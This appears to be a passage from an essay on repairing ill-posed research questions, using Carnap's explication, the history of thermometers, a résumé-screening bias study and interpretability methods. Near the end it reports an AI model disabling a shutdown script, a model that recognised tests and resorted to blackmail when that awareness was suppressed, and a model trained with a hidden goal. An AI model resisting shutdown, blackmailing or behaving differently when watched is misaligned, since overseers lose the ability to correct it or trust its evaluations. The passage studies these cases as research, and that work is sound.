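Researchers can usually repair a question that fails one of the checks. The repair depends on what went wrong, as these examples from earlier sections show.

| What went wrong | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A norm or parameter is missing | add it | Does the model favour "she" after "nurse" more than its training text does? |
| One word covers several quantities | split it and name each one | separate scores for WinoBias and StereoSet, with no overall "bias" score |
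| The question assumes that only one thing fits | change "the" to "a" | Is this a circuit that computes XOR? |
| Two concepts coincide in most cases | ask only about cases where they differ | Does the model write "they" for the technician when the text does? |
| People defend different definitions | answer under each | The share of "she" is 0.4 above an even split and equal to usage. |
| Nothing distinguishes the possible answers | drop the question | Is this tendency bias or knowledge, if both words mean the same tendency? |

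Separating two meanings of a word can remove a puzzle. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply the absurd conclusion that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology* explains, was that "confirms" has two meanings. Evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$ absolutely if $P(H \mid E)$ is above some threshold, and incrementally if $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 20% confirms the disease incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is 90%. Some of Hempel's principles are about absolute confirmation and others are about incremental confirmation, so his conclusion doesn't follow.

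Answering the question separately under each definition works well when there are only a few. If the answer is the same under all of them, the dispute doesn't affect the conclusion, and if it differs, readers can see which choice of definition changes it. But a researcher who picks the definitions after seeing the results can leave out inconvenient ones, so it is better to publish the list beforehand and include every definition that someone in the dispute would act on.

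### Explication and changing the subject

Several of these repairs are examples of what Carnap called explication. De Benedetto (2023) quotes his definition from 1950, on which explication turns an inexact, prescientific concept into a new, exact one. Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria:

- similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one
- exactness: it has explicit rules of use
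- fruitfulness: it helps to state general laws or other useful results
- simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other criteria require.

Carnap's example was replacing "warmer", as we judge it by touch, with temperature. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, a thermometer provides exact rules for applying the concept, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases. The criteria can conflict, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish and gave up some similarity to the everyday concept because the narrower category was more useful to them. Carnap also allowed one vague concept to have several exact replacements for different purposes, and he did not consider any of them the correct one.

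P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with a more exact one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. A thermometer reading, for example, doesn't settle whether an object that feels warm to one person and cold to another is really warm or cold. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, and that we lose nothing if they disappear when we speak more exactly.

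Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that the objection succeeds only when we can't restate the original problem with the new concept, because replacing the old concept then changes the subject. When we can restate it, the added precision may help to solve the problem. Pinder adds that a theorist can introduce the new concept and keep the old one, then compare the two.

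Strawson's objection also applies to bias. Suppose an applicant complains that a screening program is unfair to women because it marks down career breaks. The company swaps male and female names on the same résumés, finds no difference in the scores, and announces that the program is unbiased. The company has changed the subject, because a résumé with a career break gets the same low mark under either name. It should report the result as a test of names and investigate career breaks separately.

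### How temperature became measurable

Thermometers came before the definition of temperature that physicists use today, which doesn't depend on any particular thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Hasok Chang's book of that title, shows how widely the readings of early thermometers differed. Their makers marked each one 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then divided the distance between the two points into equal steps.

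| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A thermometer shows the volume of a liquid, so reading a temperature from it requires a law that connects volume with temperature. To test that law, you would already need to know the temperature. Someone in 1750 who asked which liquid gave the right temperature could reasonably have concluded that "the real temperature" meant nothing beyond what a chosen instrument showed.

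In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, so on his scale, where water boiled at 80, he expected the mixture to be at 40. The mercury thermometer came closest at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. John Dalton rejected De Luc's assumption in 1808.

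Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He reasoned that thermometers of one type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, where the type of glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer showed 360.5 and another 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees. Regnault still used mercury thermometers inside the apparatus to correct for a small amount of air in its tubes, where their errors were too small to matter.

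Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, researchers start from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it. If people had dropped the question about real temperature because nobody could define it yet, they would have given up too early.

Two types of thermometer could each pass Regnault's test by agreeing among themselves and still disagree with each other. The NYU notes also describe rival, poorly established scales for very high temperatures, whose main strength was their agreement with one another. The test also depends on an object having only one temperature at a time. Researchers can't assume that bias has a single value, since people with different norms may want to measure different quantities. Measures of bias might still improve as thermometers did if they all use the same norm.

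### A question about a résumé-screening model

Suppose a company uses a language model to choose which applicants to interview, and someone asks, "Is this résumé-screening model biased, and where?" Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several versions of this question. They took 111 real information technology résumés, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked the model whether to interview each one. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

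The first check asks for an estimand. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model recommends an interview for résumé $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. For race, the estimand is

$$\Delta = E[Y(x, \text{Black})] - E[Y(x, \text{White})]$$

where only the name and pronouns differ. "Biased" could also refer to the share of each group that gets an interview in practice. The two quantities can differ, as the overall and departmental comparisons did at Berkeley, so the question has to be split. Karvonen and Marks measured the effect of changing the name.

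For the second check, they adopted the norm that this effect should be zero, but their four instructions to the models were less consistent. One forbids discrimination in either direction, including in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. Another tells the model to consider whether a missing requirement is necessary or an arbitrary filter that might exclude protected groups. An average over the two doesn't show how well a model follows either, so the separate results in the appendix matter. The gap reached 15 points in some combinations of model, prompt and instruction.

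The third check is whether race can vary while the qualifications stay the same. Changing only the name seems to do this, but a name may also suggest social class, and some philosophers doubt that any such edit isolates race. Karvonen and Marks also tried replacing the names with membership of a college's alumni network, using colleges that were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mainly White (Georgetown and Emory). Models favoured the historically Black colleges, but as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. The question of whether the college affects the decision therefore has a clearer answer than the question of whether race does.

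The fourth check asks what more data would do. Suppose the name changes the decision for 15% of résumés, 13% in favour of the Black candidate and 2% in favour of the White one. The gap is 11 points, and its standard error over $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.11^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval is about ±7 points with 111 pairs and about ±0.7 points with a hundred times as many. That precision applies only to the prompt tested, and the racial gap varied a lot with the prompt. With a simple prompt, the gap was about 2 points or less in all four open models. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

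Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. Removing the passages on diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking models to write out their reasoning first eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The question "Is this model biased?" therefore needs to specify the prompt. A larger study with the simple prompt would have produced a very precise estimate near zero and missed the problem.

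The second half of the question asks where the bias is. Karvonen and Marks ran each open model on separate, artificial examples and found the direction in its activations that distinguishes Black from White candidates, and did the same for gender. Let $u$ be such a direction, with length 1, and let $b$ be the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. They replaced every activation $v$ with

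$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, every activation moves to 2. With this edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the test with colleges. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

This is strong evidence that the models used information about race and gender, because directions found in artificial examples also worked on real résumés. But the edit changed every layer at every position in the text, so it doesn't show where the bias is. The direction also can't be the bias itself, because it presumably carries information about race under the simple prompt too, where the same model showed hardly any gap. A better question is at which layers this information affects the decision under a given prompt,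 which a researcher could investigate by editing one layer at a time. Several layers might each be enough, so it is safer not to assume there is only one location.

Closing the gap doesn't show which decisions were right. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker". It cited long experience for the acceptance, and an outdated format and a background mainly in government and the military for the rejection. A company could treat the two alike by interviewing both or neither. No one stated which was wanted, but the edit moved the models toward one or the other. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%.

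Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this seems unlikely for Gemma. With a racial gap of 11 points, the largest in that experiment, raising the less favoured group to the other's level would lift the average by 5.5 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would bring the total to 11. The average actually rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model less strict.

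The original question has now become several narrower ones.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the name affect decisions under the simple prompt? | hardly, in the models tested |
| Does it with Meta's description added? | yes, by up to 11 points between Black and White candidates |
| Does editing the race and gender directions remove the effect? | almost completely |
| Does the edit leave the overall acceptance rate alone? | under the simple prompt, nearly; under the realistic one, not in every model |
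| Which layers are involved? | unknown, but testable |
| Should the model be stricter or more lenient? | the employer has to decide |

A company would still have to run the tests on its own model and prompts. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, most prompts had no detailed job description, and race and gender each had only two values. Karvonen and Marks also had no data on job performance, so they couldn't say whether the edited model chose better candidates.

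### Judging research by what it achieves

Another response is to spend less time on what a concept means and ask whether a method achieves something measurable. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this in late 2025 in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They want researchers to test their work on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal nobody can test directly yet. A proxy is good if success on it would convince you that you had moved closer to the goal.

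The proposal came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 working on. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations and how few features they used. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a lower error meant. It learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and finding that they mostly didn't.

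The approach can turn a vague question into one with an answer. The team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, and whether it was trying to preserve itself. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. The researchers tested this explanation by stating that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They could do this without a theory of what self-preservation would be in a language model.

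Critics doubt that a proxy stays reliable for long. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, considers this the framework's main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more generally to judging the work by a chosen downstream metric.

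If nobody has defined the goal, it is also unclear what the proxy should track, and better optimisation habits won't solve that. The post's leading example shows this. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This may not be the true rate. According to the post, several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours at issue. To choose between the directions, researchers need to define the model's behaviour "without awareness of the test", and they can't get that definition from the size of the effect. Google DeepMind recognises part of the difficulty when it warns that a change in behaviour may be a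 side effect of the intervention.

A proxy is safer when researchers have planted the answer, because everyone can check the result. In one exercise, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it without being told what it was. The same methods might not find a goal that nobody planted. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can help specify when success on a proxy should carry over. The two approaches work well together, because the pragmatic one exposes methods that achieve nothing and a stated estimand clarifies what a successful method has achieved.

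Sometimes the best course is to postpone a question without calling it meaningless. For example, Google DeepMind says it would be reasonable not to study lie detection until researchers have better examples of natural deception.

### Two opposite errors

A researcher can keep collecting data on a question that has no answer. One sign of this is that both sides predict the same result for every proposed experiment. Another is that researchers accept each new finding but argue about whether it shows "real" bias or "real" deception. Estimates may also settle on a different value for each definition. Barring the contested word, as Chalmers suggests, is an easy test at this point.

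The opposite error is to call a question ill-posed because it is hard or because the answer is unwelcome. People who do this often can't say what is wrong with the question, and they may object only after seeing the results or only to the other side's findings. Suppose a company learns that its model has an 11-point gap between names and replies that "bias" has no agreed definition. That is true, but the effect of the name is still 11 points. The objection is an excuse when someone uses the vagueness of a broad question to avoid a narrower one that is available.

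Experiments on an ill-posed question waste time, though their data may later help with a better question. Dismissing a good question can leave a harm in place, and there may be no further data to reveal the mistake. This is a reason to try to repair a question before dropping it.

A time limit helps with the first error but can encourage the second. Google DeepMind recommends exploring a topic freely for a set period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for an objective test and moving on if researchers can't find one. A commenter on the *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* post, objecting to its emphasis on foreseeable impact, asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. The advice and the objection are easier to reconcile if the limit applies to the wording of the question. A researcher who has spent two weeks without getting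 a result that could count against any answer has good reason to reword the question, but much less reason to abandon the topic.

### What to write down before an experiment

Answering a few questions in writing takes an afternoon and can save months:

1. What number would answer the question, and for which model, inputs and prompts?
2. What would a model without the property do, and whose standard says so?
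3. What would a case look like in which the property is present and its nearest rival is absent?
4. If we had unlimited data of this kind, which answers would still be possible?
5. How could our measure improve while the thing we care about stays the same or gets worse?
6. What result would make both sides agree?

The last question works best if the two sides answer it separately before discussing it. In the résumé case, a critic might write that she would accept the model if changing names moved the interview rate by less than two points under each of the company's 20 actual prompts. The manager might write that he would withdraw the model if the gap exceeded five points under any of them. They still have to decide what to do about a gap between two and five points, but they can now run the test. If the critic writes instead that no result would satisfy her, because she objects to letting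 a program choose whom to interview, they have learned that they disagree about something that testing the model can't settle.
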